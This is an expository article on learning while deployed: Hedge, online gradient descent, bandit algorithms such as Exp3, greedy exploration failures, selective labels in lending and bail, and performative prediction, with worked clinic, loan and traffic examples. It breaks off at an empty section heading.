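# Learning while doing in automated decision systems: online learning, uncertainty about untried policies, and conservative updates

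## The decision loop and classical online learning

Online learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with systems that keep learning while in use. In the more familiar batch learning, an algorithm learns a rule from a fixed set of past examples, and the system then applies that rule without changing it. An online system makes a decision, observes the result, adjusts its rule and decides again. Software that chooses which message to send a patient, which loan to grant or which code edit to suggest can work this way.

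William Thompson, a pioneer of adaptive medical trials, argued in 1933 that even "meagre" data may fairly guide a decision that cannot wait for more. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, quotes him to explain why a doctor might look at the treatments already completed before choosing the next one. But a rule that changes on thin evidence can get worse and harm the people it decides about. Engineers often respond by making each update conservative, so that the system stays close to its previous behavior. Whether that is the right default depends on what information the system receives, whether its decisions change the people it serves, and what "conservative" means.

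### The loop and its vocabulary

A *case* arrives, such as a patient with an appointment, a loan application, or an open file in a code editor. The system applies its *policy*, a possibly random rule for choosing an *action* based on what the system knows about the case. It records the result of the action as a number, the *reward*, and updates the policy before the next case. One pass through these steps is a *round*.

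The *value* of a policy is the average reward it would earn if it made all the decisions. A clinic can roughly calculate the value of its current policy from its records, but it has to estimate the value of a policy it has never run. Most of the difficulty in the subject comes from making that estimate.

In a hypothetical clinic, software chooses one of five text reminders for each patient. It records a 1 if the patient turns up and a 0 otherwise. The default reminder succeeds 50% of the time, one alternative 60%, and the other three 40%. The software does not have these rates in advance. Over 10,000 patients, the default would bring in about 5,000 people, the best alternative about 6,000, and each of the weak ones about 4,000. A policy that picks a reminder at random has a value of 0.46. A policy that sends the default to 90% of patients and the best alternative to the other 10% has a value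 of 0.51.

*Regret* measures the reward a system loses by having to learn. It is the total reward the best fixed action or policy in hindsight would have earned over all rounds, minus the total reward the system earned. A clinic that never leaves its default has a regret of about 1,000 successes, and one that always chooses at random has a regret of about 1,400. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per patient shrinks towards zero, and in that sense the system has learned.

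What the system can learn in each round depends on its feedback. With *full feedback*, it sees what every available action would have earned. With *bandit feedback*, it sees only what its chosen action earned. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler learns nothing about the machines left unplayed. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's 2026 foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a program that must pick one of ten labels for each item. If the program then receives the correct label, that shows how all ten guesses would have fared. If it is told only whether its guess was right, a wrong guess leaves nine possible labels. In some systems, only certain actions produce any feedback. Users of a spam filter can correct it only on the emails that reach the inbox, and a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

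### Hedge

Classical online learning starts with full feedback. In *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1997) introduce the problem with a gambler who keeps losing at the horse races and lets a group of friends bet for him instead. He divides a fixed stake among them for each race according to how well they have been doing. He aims to finish the season with nearly as much money as if he had given the whole stake to the luckiest friend every time.

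Their method, Hedge, builds on an earlier algorithm by Littlestone and Warmuth. To show how it works on the reminders, we assume for now that the clinic can see how each patient would have responded to all five.

1. Give each reminder a weight of 1.
2. When a patient comes up, choose a reminder at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Look at the reward each of the five would have earned with this patient.
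4. Multiply each weight by exp(η × reward), and go back to step 2.

The number η (eta) is the *learning rate*. Because the multiplications accumulate, the probability of choosing a reminder is proportional to exp(η × its total past reward). A reminder with ten more successes than another has exp(10η) times its weight, whether the lead came from the first ten patients or the last ten.

With η at 0.036, a value explained below, and with every reminder performing exactly at its average rate, the probabilities move like this:

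| Patients so far | Best alternative (60%) | Default (50%) | Each weak reminder (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 32% | 22% | 15% |
| 500 | 80% | 13% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Hedge never commits outright to a winner. It leans towards the leader, and it leans harder as the lead grows.

The guarantee that made the algorithm famous has a short proof. Write N for the number of options and T for the number of rounds, and follow the sum of all the weights. The sum starts at N. It ends at least as large as the best option's own weight, which is exp(η × best total reward). In between, each round multiplies the sum by the average of exp(η × reward) under the current probabilities. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma caps that factor at exp(η × Hedge's expected reward in the round + η²/8). Chaining the rounds together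 and taking logarithms gives

expected regret ≤ (ln N) / η + ηT / 8.

The first term is the cost of starting out ignorant, and it falls as η rises. The second is the cost of reacting to noise, and it grows with η. The two balance at η = √(8 ln N / T), where the bound becomes

expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

For five reminders and 10,000 patients, η is about 0.036 and the bound is about 90 successes. Hedge would therefore bring in at least about 5,910 patients in expectation, compared with 6,000 for a clinic that knew the best reminder from the first day. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the result for losses of up to L instead of 1. The bound is then L times as large, with η tuned to match.

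The bound grows slowly with the number of options. Fifty reminders instead of five would raise it from 90 to 140. The clinic can also run Hedge over whole policies. If it sorts patients into two age groups, there are 25 ways to assign one of five reminders to each group, and competing with the best of the 25 raises the bound only to about 127. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of patients, so four times as many patients doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on regret per patient.

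A clinic may not know in advance how many patients it will see. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, shows that a decreasing learning rate, √(4 ln N / t) in round t, keeps regret below √(T ln N) after any number of rounds T. Here the bound is 127 successes, about 40% higher than if the horizon were known.

*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on the square-root rate in the worst case. To see why, suppose all five reminders work exactly half the time and their results are independent. Every strategy then earns 5,000 successes on average, but the luckiest reminder will finish about 58 above that by chance. Regret compares the system with that reminder, so part of the guarantee of 90 covers a shortfall that no learner could avoid and that makes no difference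 to patients.

### How fast to move

The learning rate η already controls how conservative the updates are. With η at a tenth of its tuned value, Hedge shifts its choices very slowly, and after 1,000 patients it still sends the best reminder to only 32% of them. If results follow their averages, it loses about 440 successes by the end of the example, compared with about 45 at the tuned value. Updating this slowly loses many successes when one option is consistently better.

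With success rates this stable, the clinic could drop the damping and use follow-the-leader, a rule that sends whichever reminder has the best record so far. Seldin gives an argument that, when full feedback comes from independent draws at fixed rates, this rule's expected shortfall against the best option stops growing with time. A rough calculation for the reminder example puts the shortfall below ten successes over all 10,000 patients. The bound of 90 applies to the worst possible sequence of results, and the shortfall on ordinary sequences can be much smaller.

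Follow-the-leader fails badly on unfavorable sequences of results. Suppose reminder A earns half a point for the first patient and reminder B earns nothing. After that, B works for every even-numbered patient and A for every odd-numbered one. The leader is then always the reminder that is about to fail, so follow-the-leader earns nothing from the second patient onward. Either reminder used throughout would have earned about 5,000 points over 10,000 patients, and Hedge, tuned for two options, would finish at most 59 points behind the better one. A small learning rate therefore protects against misleading past results. This protection matters a good deal if results come from spammers or competitors who adapt, and much less if they come from a stable population of patients.

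The starting weights matter as well as the learning rate. Freund and Schapire let the user set unequal starting weights to reflect prior belief, which replaces ln N in the bound with ln(1/p), where p is the starting probability of the option used for comparison. Suppose the clinic trusts its default and starts with 96% on it and 1% on each alternative. With η retuned, the bound on the shortfall against the best reminder rises from 90 to about 152 successes, while the shortfall against the default itself is at most about 77. Strongly favoring the familiar option weakens the guarantee against the best reminder, but the logarithm keeps the increase modest as long as every alternative starts with some weight.

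### Gradient descent and the penalty for moving

Hedge suits a list of options. Many systems instead have a model with adjustable numbers, such as the weights in a formula that predicts whether a patient will attend. The standard method for such models is *online gradient descent*, which *Constrained Online Two-stage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) describes. In each round, the algorithm acts with the current numbers, observes the cost function for that round, then shifts the numbers a short way in the direction that lowers the function fastest. If the shift takes them outside the permitted range, the algorithm moves them to the nearest permitted point.

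Suppose the formula predicts attendance as a weighted sum of facts about the patient, and the loss is the squared error. If the formula predicts 0.7 and the patient does not attend, the error is 0.7, and each weight falls by 2η × 0.7 × the value of the fact it multiplies. With η at 0.05, the weight on a fact whose value is 1 falls by 0.07, and the weight on a fact whose value is 0 does not change. For losses that are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and not too steep, regret again grows only as the square root of the number of rounds.

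The two algorithms look unrelated, one multiplying and the other subtracting. Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, derive both from a single compromise. An update should be *corrective*, meaning that it would do better if the same case came up again. It should also be *conservative*, meaning that it keeps what earlier rounds taught, and since the current weights are the only record of those rounds, it should stay close to them. In terms of reward, the new position is the one that maximises

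η × (reward on the latest round) − (distance from the last position).

The choice of distance determines the algorithm. If it is half the squared straight-line distance, the solution adds η times the gradient of the reward, which is gradient descent. If the positions are probabilities and the distance is the *KL divergence*, the solution is Hedge. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a new distribution w and an old one s, it is the sum over all options of w × ln(w/s). Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, makes each new probability proportional to the old one times exp(η × reward).

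Each of the five reminders has a 20% chance of being chosen, and only the best alternative would have worked with the latest patient. In one step at a learning rate of 0.036, Hedge raises that reminder's probability to 20.6% and gradient descent raises it to 22.9%. From 1%, Hedge would raise it to 1.04% and gradient descent to nearly 4%. Hedge's KL divergence penalty depends on proportional change, so the probability of a rare option rises slowly at first. The same learning rate can therefore produce much more cautious updates with one method than with the other.

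The guarantees also differ. Kivinen and Warmuth consider a noise-free prediction task where each input is +1 or −1 and only a few inputs matter. With 1,000 inputs, three of which matter, their upper bounds on total squared error are 3,000 for gradient descent and about 137 for the multiplicative method. The ranking reverses when every input matters equally and each example involves just one of them. Their experiments on simple artificial data showed both patterns. An instruction to stay close to the last policy therefore needs to specify how to measure closeness.

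For a fixed η, Hedge's position also maximises η × total past reward minus the KL divergence from the *starting* position, which follows from an exercise in Seldin's book. Staying near yesterday's policy is therefore the same constraint here as staying near the original one, and the accumulated evidence steadily outweighs it. The training of modern policies uses a modified form of the same penalty.

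Kivinen and Warmuth advise a small η when outcomes are noisy or unreliable, so that one odd case cannot cause a radical change, and a large η when the good solutions are probably far from the starting point. The advice to be conservative therefore depends on a guess about where the good policies are. A penalty does not always keep steps small, because both derivations use the slope at the old position to approximate the slope at the new one. Kivinen and Warmuth describe a case with an unbounded loss in which the weights swing from one extreme to the other even though the outcomes stay constant.

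"Conservative" has three meanings here, and they can conflict. A *small-step update* keeps the new policy close to the previous one, as a low learning rate does. A *pessimistic choice* ranks policies by a low estimate of their value, so that uncertainty counts against a policy. A *baseline constraint* requires that total reward never fall more than a set fraction below what the policy already in use would have produced.

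### When the guarantee applies

Hedge's bound holds even if the future does not resemble the past, which makes it unusually robust. It does not guarantee good results, however, because it only compares Hedge with the best *fixed* option. Suppose one reminder works for 60% of the first 5,000 patients and 40% of the next 5,000, while another does the reverse. Either reminder would work for 5,000 patients if used throughout, and Hedge's guarantee is relative to that total. A clinic that switched reminders at the right moment would reach 6,000.

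A regret bound also shows that the system did nearly as well as it could have done with any fixed option only if the system's earlier choices don't affect later results. Seldin's analysis meets this condition by fixing the whole table of results, for every option in every round, before the first decision. Freund and Schapire let the losses in a round depend on the probabilities the algorithm is currently using. Their inequality still holds, but it compares the system with the best single option in the table that actually came about. If patients who get many urgent texts start to ignore all texts, then a clinic that had sent gentle ones from the start would have produced a different table. Regret against the original table doesn't measure how that clinic would have fared.

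The other requirement is full feedback, which is available in some real problems. An investor can look up the day's return on every stock, including those not bought. *From Many Models, One* (2025) uses Hedge to combine macroeconomic forecasts, and the published figure is enough to score every forecast, regardless of its weight in the combination. The clinic, however, sends each patient one of five texts and learns only whether that patient came, not how the same patient would have responded to the other four. For the version of Hedge that Seldin adapts to this case, the missing feedback multiplies the worst-case guarantee by about the square root of the number of options.

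## Learning only from the decisions actually taken

With bandit feedback, the policy determines which data the system collects. A clinic that never sends a particular reminder gets no evidence about it, however many patients it treats. If a system underrates an option and stops choosing it, it never gets the results that would correct the mistake.

### How a greedy system gets stuck

In the full-feedback version of the reminder example, follow-the-leader lost fewer than ten successes over 10,000 patients. Under bandit feedback, the same rule is called *greedy*. Suppose the clinic tries each of its five reminders on one patient, then always sends the one with the highest average. The best reminder works 60% of the time, so it has a 40% chance of failing on its first patient. If it fails and another reminder succeeds, the clinic will never send the best one again, because its average will stay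 at zero, while the other's recorded success will keep its average above zero.

The other four all fail with probability 0.5 × 0.6³, or about 11%. The chance of losing the best reminder this way is therefore 0.4 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6³), or about 36%. When that happens, every later patient gets a text that works at most half the time, and the clinic loses about 1,000 successes or more. The average loss from this kind of accident is at least 357 successes, and it grows in proportion to the number of patients. The total loss is higher, since the best reminder can also succeed at first and fall behind later.

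*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out when a greedy system can get stuck like this. The obstacle is a *decoy*, the paper's term for an alternative set of success rates in which the option the system keeps choosing has its true rate and is the best option. A clinic that keeps sending its default reminder learns that it works for 50% of patients. That result fits the true rates, but it would fit equally well if the other four reminders all worked for 40%. The clinic can't find out which is the case by collecting more data on the default.

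If a decoy exists, a greedy system that has tried each option once has some chance, possibly very small, of choosing the wrong one forever. Without a decoy, its regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. Prior knowledge can rule out decoys. For example, if a clinic knew that the success rates of its two reminders added up to 110%, it could work out that one succeeds for 60% of patients after finding that the other succeeds for 50%. But Slivkins and colleagues found decoys for almost all instances of several standard problems, including those where the reward is a linear function of the option's features.

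### Exp3 and the price of missing feedback

A system can protect itself by choosing at random and correcting for the probability of each choice. Exp3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", adapts Hedge in this way. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes Exp3 in terms of losses, so here a missed appointment counts as 1 and a kept one as 0.

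1. Give every reminder the same probability.
2. Draw a reminder from the current probabilities, send it and observe the loss.
3. Divide that loss by the probability the reminder had of being drawn. Enter 0 for all the others.
4. Add these estimates to a running total for each reminder. Make each new probability proportional to exp(−η × estimated total loss), and go back to step 2.

The division makes up for the rounds in which the reminder was not sent. Suppose a reminder has a 20% probability of being chosen and the patient would miss the appointment after receiving it. If Exp3 sends that reminder, it records a loss of 1 / 0.2 = 5 for it. If Exp3 sends a different one, it records 0 for the first. The expected value is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1, the same loss it would record with full feedback. The same division works for rewards, and analysts also use it to reweight old logs.

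For K actions and T rounds, with η set to √(2 ln K / (TK)), the guarantee is

expected regret ≤ √(2TK ln K).

For the clinic, this comes to about 401 successes, compared with about 90 under full feedback. Exp3 would still bring in at least about 5,600 patients on average, well above the 5,000 for a clinic that always uses its default.

The factor of K comes from noise in the estimates. They are right on average, but an action with probability p can produce an estimate as large as 1/p. In the proof, each round adds a noise term of at most η/2 × 1/p, where p is the probability of the action drawn. When 1/p is averaged over the draw, each action contributes p × 1/p = 1, so the average is K even if the probabilities are uneven. With 96% on the default and 1% on each of the other four actions, it is 0.96/0.96 + 4 × 0.01/0.01 = 5. Hedge's noise term of ηT/8 therefore becomes ηKT/2, and with η retuned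 the bound is 2√K times as large. The √K comes from the missing feedback, and the 2 comes from a cruder inequality that the proof needs because the estimates can exceed 1.

Adding options therefore raises the bound much more than it did with full feedback. Going from five reminders to fifty raises the full-feedback bound from 90 to 140, but raises Exp3's from 401 to about 1,980. A clinic that kept its default would lose about 1,000, so Exp3's guarantee for fifty reminders is no use at this scale.

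No algorithm can avoid the √K. Over 10,000 patients, at least one of five reminders is tried at most 2,000 times, which is too few to distinguish reliably between a success rate of 50% and one about two percentage points higher. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi turn this argument into a lower bound of √(TK)/20. For the clinic, that is only 11 lost successes, but the bound grows at the same rate as Exp3's guarantee, apart from the logarithm.

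The noise also means that a low learning rate doesn't keep updates small when the action is rare. Exp3's tuned learning rate in the example is 0.008, less than a quarter of Hedge's. But if a reminder with a 1% probability goes out and fails, its estimated loss is 100, and that one patient's result cuts the reminder's probability to about 0.45%.

The figure of 401 is also an average over many runs, and one run can go much worse. A variant called Exp3.P limits this risk by mixing in some uniform exploration and slightly biasing the estimates. In the example, its guarantee is that 95% of runs lose no more than about 2,470 successes. The clinic would lose 2,000 by always sending one of the weak reminders, so the guarantee would be useful only with far more patients.

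### Lending and bail

A lender gets no feedback on the applicants it refuses. This is called *selective labels*, meaning that outcomes appear only for the cases the system accepts. Bail has the same problem, since a court can't observe whether a defendant it detained would have reoffended.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows why a fixed threshold can stay wrong. Suppose a bank lends only to people with credit scores above 700, and all of them repay. People who score between 650 and 700 would also be worth lending to, but the bank has no record of them. Many learning algorithms change a rule only when it makes errors on the recorded data. These data contain no errors, so the threshold won't move even if the bank retrains every month. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that under these conditions a bank that starts out too strict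 never reaches the best rule, even when that rule is itself a simple threshold. A bank that starts out too lenient sees the defaults, so its mistake is easier to correct.

They also simulated a new bank using the distribution of FICO credit scores in the United States. The bank began with a credit-score threshold, collected repayment data, fitted a standard statistical model and then lent to everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was above 70%. Starting thresholds of 650 or more produced essentially useless lending rules even with 10,000 sampled scores, so extra data from above the threshold did not make up for having none from below it. More lenient starting thresholds could produce nearly optimal rules.

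Their remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of a loan, though not necessarily an equal one. One of their policies accepts everyone who looks creditworthy and accepts the rest with a probability that falls as their predicted score falls. The system then divides each result by the probability of acceptance, as Exp3 does, to recover what the whole population would have shown. With enough data, it can get arbitrarily close to the best rule.

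Lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom a bank would otherwise refuse can cost little. Kilbertus and colleagues value a repaid loan at 0.3 units and a default at −0.7 when the break-even repayment rate is 70%. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants a month because it expects only 60% of them to repay. Lending to a random 5% of them would cost it about 5 units if that estimate is right. If 80% would repay, the bank forgoes 100 units a month by refusing them all, and it could usually discover its error from the 50 trial loans.

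The experiment on pretrial and parole decisions used records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, whom officials had screened with a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS. The fixed-threshold policy did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. After 100 of the 200 rounds, they had higher total utility since the start, even counting the utility lost to exploring. They also produced smaller differences in release rates between white defendants and others. The experiment was a simulation that treated the records as complete, although they probably suffer from selective labels too. It also leaves open whether a court may ethically release people partly at random.

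Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove with a small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining on accepted cases alone can end up as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows. In a loan version of the example, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten belong to a common type and one in ten to a rare type. The model has one adjustable number, and raising it increases the predicted repayment of the rare type while lowering that of the common type. With data on everyone, the best setting is zero, which treats the two types alike. But any setting above zero makes the bank accept only the rare type. Those applicants all repay, so retraining pushes the number to its maximum. The model then predicts default, as confidently as it can, for the 90% of applicants to whom the bank never lent.

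Valdrighi and colleagues also offer a way to learn without random acceptances. Their method gives each refused applicant a range of possible repayment rates, based on similar people whom the bank accepted, and trains the model against the worst case in that range. In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants per round, the resulting model performed almost as well as one with access to every outcome. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a related algorithm that predicts the missing outcomes and allows for error in the predictions. In three partly simulated environments, it did about as well as one with access to all outcomes.

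The worst-case method has to assume how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants. Data from a fixed threshold can't determine this, and in one experiment Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small group of randomly accepted applicants. In their main simulation, the method tolerated errors of up to 50% in the assumed value, but a real bank could not know how large its error was without some exploration.

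The problem gets harder if a person made the earlier decisions. A judge may notice something in court that never enters the file, so the defendants the judge released can differ from detained defendants with identical records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then give only a range for an algorithm's performance. An exact estimate requires that, among defendants with the same record, the decision to release was unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

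### When varied cases do the exploring

Despite these failures, greedy systems often do well in tests. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) compared methods for *contextual bandits*, bandit problems where the system knows something about each case before it acts. They took more than 500 datasets with known answers, treated each possible answer as an action, and showed the learner only the result of the action it chose.

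The best method overall, RegCB, estimates a plausible range for each action's loss and picks the action with the lowest plausible loss. Plain greedy came a close second. Across the 330 datasets in the main comparison, RegCB's significant wins over greedy outnumbered its significant losses by only seven. Greedy's significant wins over ε-greedy, which chooses at random in a small share of rounds, outnumbered its significant losses by 54.

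The likely reason is that the cases varied. Suppose a clinic's model predicts that drivers respond best to a text about parking, and that bus passengers respond best to a text with a timetable. The clinic keeps sending both texts, so it keeps correcting its estimates of both without experimenting. If the effect of each text follows a simple formula based on facts about the patient, results from patients who get a text also improve predictions of how it would affect patients who don't.

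Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy succeeds when the formula is linear and the cases are varied enough. It can fail when they vary too little, for instance if one text looks worse than the others for every patient, so the clinic never sends it. If the clinic can assume only that similar patients respond similarly, greedy can get stuck in almost every instance, even with varied patients. The simulated bank used a simple formula, but its predictions for people below the threshold were still poor.

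The 2018 ranking also depended on how losses were encoded and how the methods were tuned. Recording a right answer as 0 and a wrong one as 1, instead of −1 and 0, increased RegCB's margin over greedy from 7 datasets to 64. When Bietti and colleagues tuned each method separately for every dataset, greedy fell behind three of its four main rivals. Most of the datasets offered only two actions, which leaves few options to overlook, although greedy and RegCB also performed almost equally well on the 36 held-out datasets with ten or more. None of the datasets changed over time, so the comparison provides little evidence about how the methods handle an option that improves after the system has dropped it. Logs from a greedy system are also a poor basis for judging other policies later, because they contain little data on the actions the system avoided.

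A clinic with varied patients and a good model may therefore need little deliberate exploration. The results are much less reassuring for a lender with a fixed threshold or a clinic that knows nothing about its patients.

### Late results and batches

The calculations so far assume that each result arrives before the next decision. But a loan can take years to repay, and a clinic that sends reminders a week ahead may send hundreds more before it knows whether the first one worked.

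The effect of delay depends on whether success rates are stable or change over time. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm with close to the best possible regret in both situations. When rates are stable, delay adds regret of roughly the largest number of results outstanding at any time, multiplied by the average gap between an option and the best one. If 500 results are always outstanding, the clinic loses about 500 × 0.14 = 70 additional successes, as many as it would lose by choosing the first 500 reminders at random. This loss stays the same however many patients follow.

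If the results follow no stable pattern, regret grows roughly as √(TK) + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. With 10,000 patients and a delay of 500 patients each, √D is about 2,240, ten times √(TK). These formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so they don't predict actual losses, but they show that delay can become the main source of regret and that its contribution keeps growing with the number of patients. The algorithm begins by assuming stable rates but still occasionally sends options that appear poor. If the results of those options improve enough, it switches to a method designed for the worst case.

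Many systems also update in batches. One fixed policy runs for a day or a month, and engineers then retrain it on the data collected. Kilbertus and colleagues consider updating after every decision impractical in most applications, although Bietti and colleagues note that continuous updates are common in interactive products. Public agencies often have to update in batches. A tax authority, for example, selects all the returns it will audit for a given year and learns of any misreporting only after the audits. In *Beyond Ads*, Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) warn against applying methods that worked in online advertising to problems like this without adapting them.

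The delay results also give a rough estimate of how many successes are lost to batching. In a batch of 500, the first result is delayed by nearly 500 decisions and the last by none. With stable success rates, the added loss is again at most about 70 successes. Without stable rates, √D falls to about 1,580, because the total delay D is about half what it was before.

Updating in batches makes greedy choices riskier in one respect. A greedy clinic that knows nothing about its patients sends the same text to all 500, so it has learned nothing about the other four texts by the time it updates. Splitting the batch evenly would give 100 results for each text, enough to estimate each success rate with a standard error of about five percentage points. An update based on those results is much less noisy than one based on a single patient, so there is less reason to keep it small.

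## When decisions change the people and the data

So far the clinic's choices have determined which results it sees, but not how well each reminder works. Many decisions also change the people they are about. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce *performative* predictions, which influence the outcomes they forecast.

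The problem is older than the research field, which Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) date to that paper. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that statistics and economic theory alone could not forecast the economy, because an authoritative forecast would change what people did. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave a partial answer by showing that at least one forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome stays within a fixed range and changes smoothly with the forecast.

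*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses a traffic model to show how a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a trip normally takes 30 minutes and rain adds 10. For each minute the forecast exceeds 30, enough drivers stay away to shorten the trip by half a minute. If the forecast is 40 minutes, the trip takes 35. The forecast matches the actual trip time only at about 36.7 minutes.

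### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is deployed. They call D the *distribution map*. In their basic framework D does not change, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution.

If θ moves by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance, where ε is the map's *sensitivity*. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average amount by which points would have to shift to turn one into the other. In the rain example, ε is 0.5.

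A model is *stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. It is *optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces don't favor any other model, even one that would do better once deployed. The greedy clinic had a similar problem with its default reminder.

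Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which we can adapt to loans. Half of a bank's borrowers are risky and half are safe. If the bank predicted a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of the risky borrowers and 30% of the safe ones would default. Changing a prediction changes the interest rate, so each percentage point that a prediction moves away from 50% moves the true default rate by 0.2 percentage points in the same direction.

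The stable model predicts that 75% of the risky borrowers will default, and 75% do. The optimal model, which minimizes average squared error, predicts 83%, but only 77% default. Its error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions make the risky borrowers default more often and the safe ones less often, and both groups become easier to predict.

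Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. "Optimal" here means only having the lowest prediction error, so a bank could reach the optimum by harming its risky borrowers. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that efficient methods can always make accurate predictions, however the predictions affect the data, but that these predictions are often undesirable.

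### When repeated retraining settles

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining on the latest batch. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

The other two symbols describe the loss function. Retraining means finding the θ at which the average slope of the loss is zero. γ is the minimum rate at which the slope rises as θ increases, so a high γ means the loss curves sharply. β is the maximum rate at which the slope changes as the data or θ change.

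If the data shift by a distance s, the slope at the old solution changes by at most βs. Retraining brings the slope back to zero, which moves the model by at most βs/γ. That move shifts the data again, by at most ε times its length, so each round of retraining moves the model at most εβ/γ times as far as the previous round did. If this factor is below 1, the moves shrink toward zero.

For the rain forecast with squared error, γ and β are equal and the factor is 0.5. Retraining from a forecast of 40 gives 35, then 37.5, then 36.25, and the error halves each time.

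The condition is sufficient but can be far stricter than necessary in practice. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran a loan simulation in which applicants adjusted details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. The guarantee required ε below about 0.011, but full retraining still converged with ε at 100. Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining diverged at larger values of ε. They also constructed cases showing that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's assumptions is dropped. In one example with an abrupt reaction, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise. No stable forecast exists, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

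### What a smaller step can fix

Small steps can help when people react strongly against a forecast. Let θ be a forecast of congestion relative to an ordinary day, where negative numbers mean lighter traffic. Drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high, and congestion turns out to be 1 − 1.5θ. The sensitivity is 1.5 and γ/β is 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The stable forecast is 0.4, because 1 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

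Full retraining means publishing the last observed congestion as the next forecast. The alternative is to move the forecast only halfway towards that observation. The table also includes a road where congestion is 1 + 1.5θ, perhaps because bus passengers who expect delays decide to drive.

| Update | 1 − 1.5θ, full | 1 − 1.5θ, halfway | 1 + 1.5θ, full | 1 + 1.5θ, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
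| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.375 | 2.5 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.406 | 4.75 | 1.906 |
| 4 | −1.625 | 0.398 | 8.125 | 2.883 |

On the first road, full retraining overshoots by more each time, while the halfway updates settle at 0.4. If each update covers a fraction η of the gap, it multiplies the distance from 0.4 by 1 − 2.5η, so the updates converge for any positive η below 0.8. Convergence is slow when η is very small. With η at 0.01, the distance takes about 27 updates to halve.

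On the second road, the stable forecast is −2, and each update multiplies the distance from it by 1 + 0.5η. This factor is above 1 for every positive η, so no positive step size brings the forecast to −2. Even with η at 0.01, the distance doubles about every 139 updates. If the steps shrank fast enough, the forecast would eventually settle, but further from −2 than it started. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the same kind of self-reinforcing response to prove that gradient descent can fail with any choice of positive step sizes once ε reaches γ/β.

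A limit on each update, whether a low learning rate or a KL penalty, therefore prevents overshooting but can't correct a move in the wrong direction. To correct the direction, the traffic service needs to know how drivers react to its forecasts. If it knows that congestion changes linearly with the forecast, two forecasts are enough. Forecasts of 0 and 1 produce congestion of 1 and 2.5 on the second road, so the slope is 1.5 and the stable forecast is −2. Publishing a second forecast to learn how drivers react is a form of exploration.

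Finding a stable model can be much harder when the model has many parameters. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once the factor εβ/γ, which they call ρ, passes 1. This is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. The result holds even with squared error and data that respond linearly to the model.

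How far ρ must exceed 1 before the problem becomes hard depends on the precision required. With an error tolerance of 0.001, their construction for squared error needs a ρ of about 1.07, and tighter tolerances bring the threshold closer to 1. If ρ exceeds 1 by about the fourth power of the tolerance, an efficient algorithm exists. The hardness result is worst-case, so it doesn't rule out easy problems such as the one-number traffic forecast, where ρ is 1.5. Engineers could force ρ below 1 by adding a penalty that raises γ, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the stable models worth finding.

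### How often to deploy

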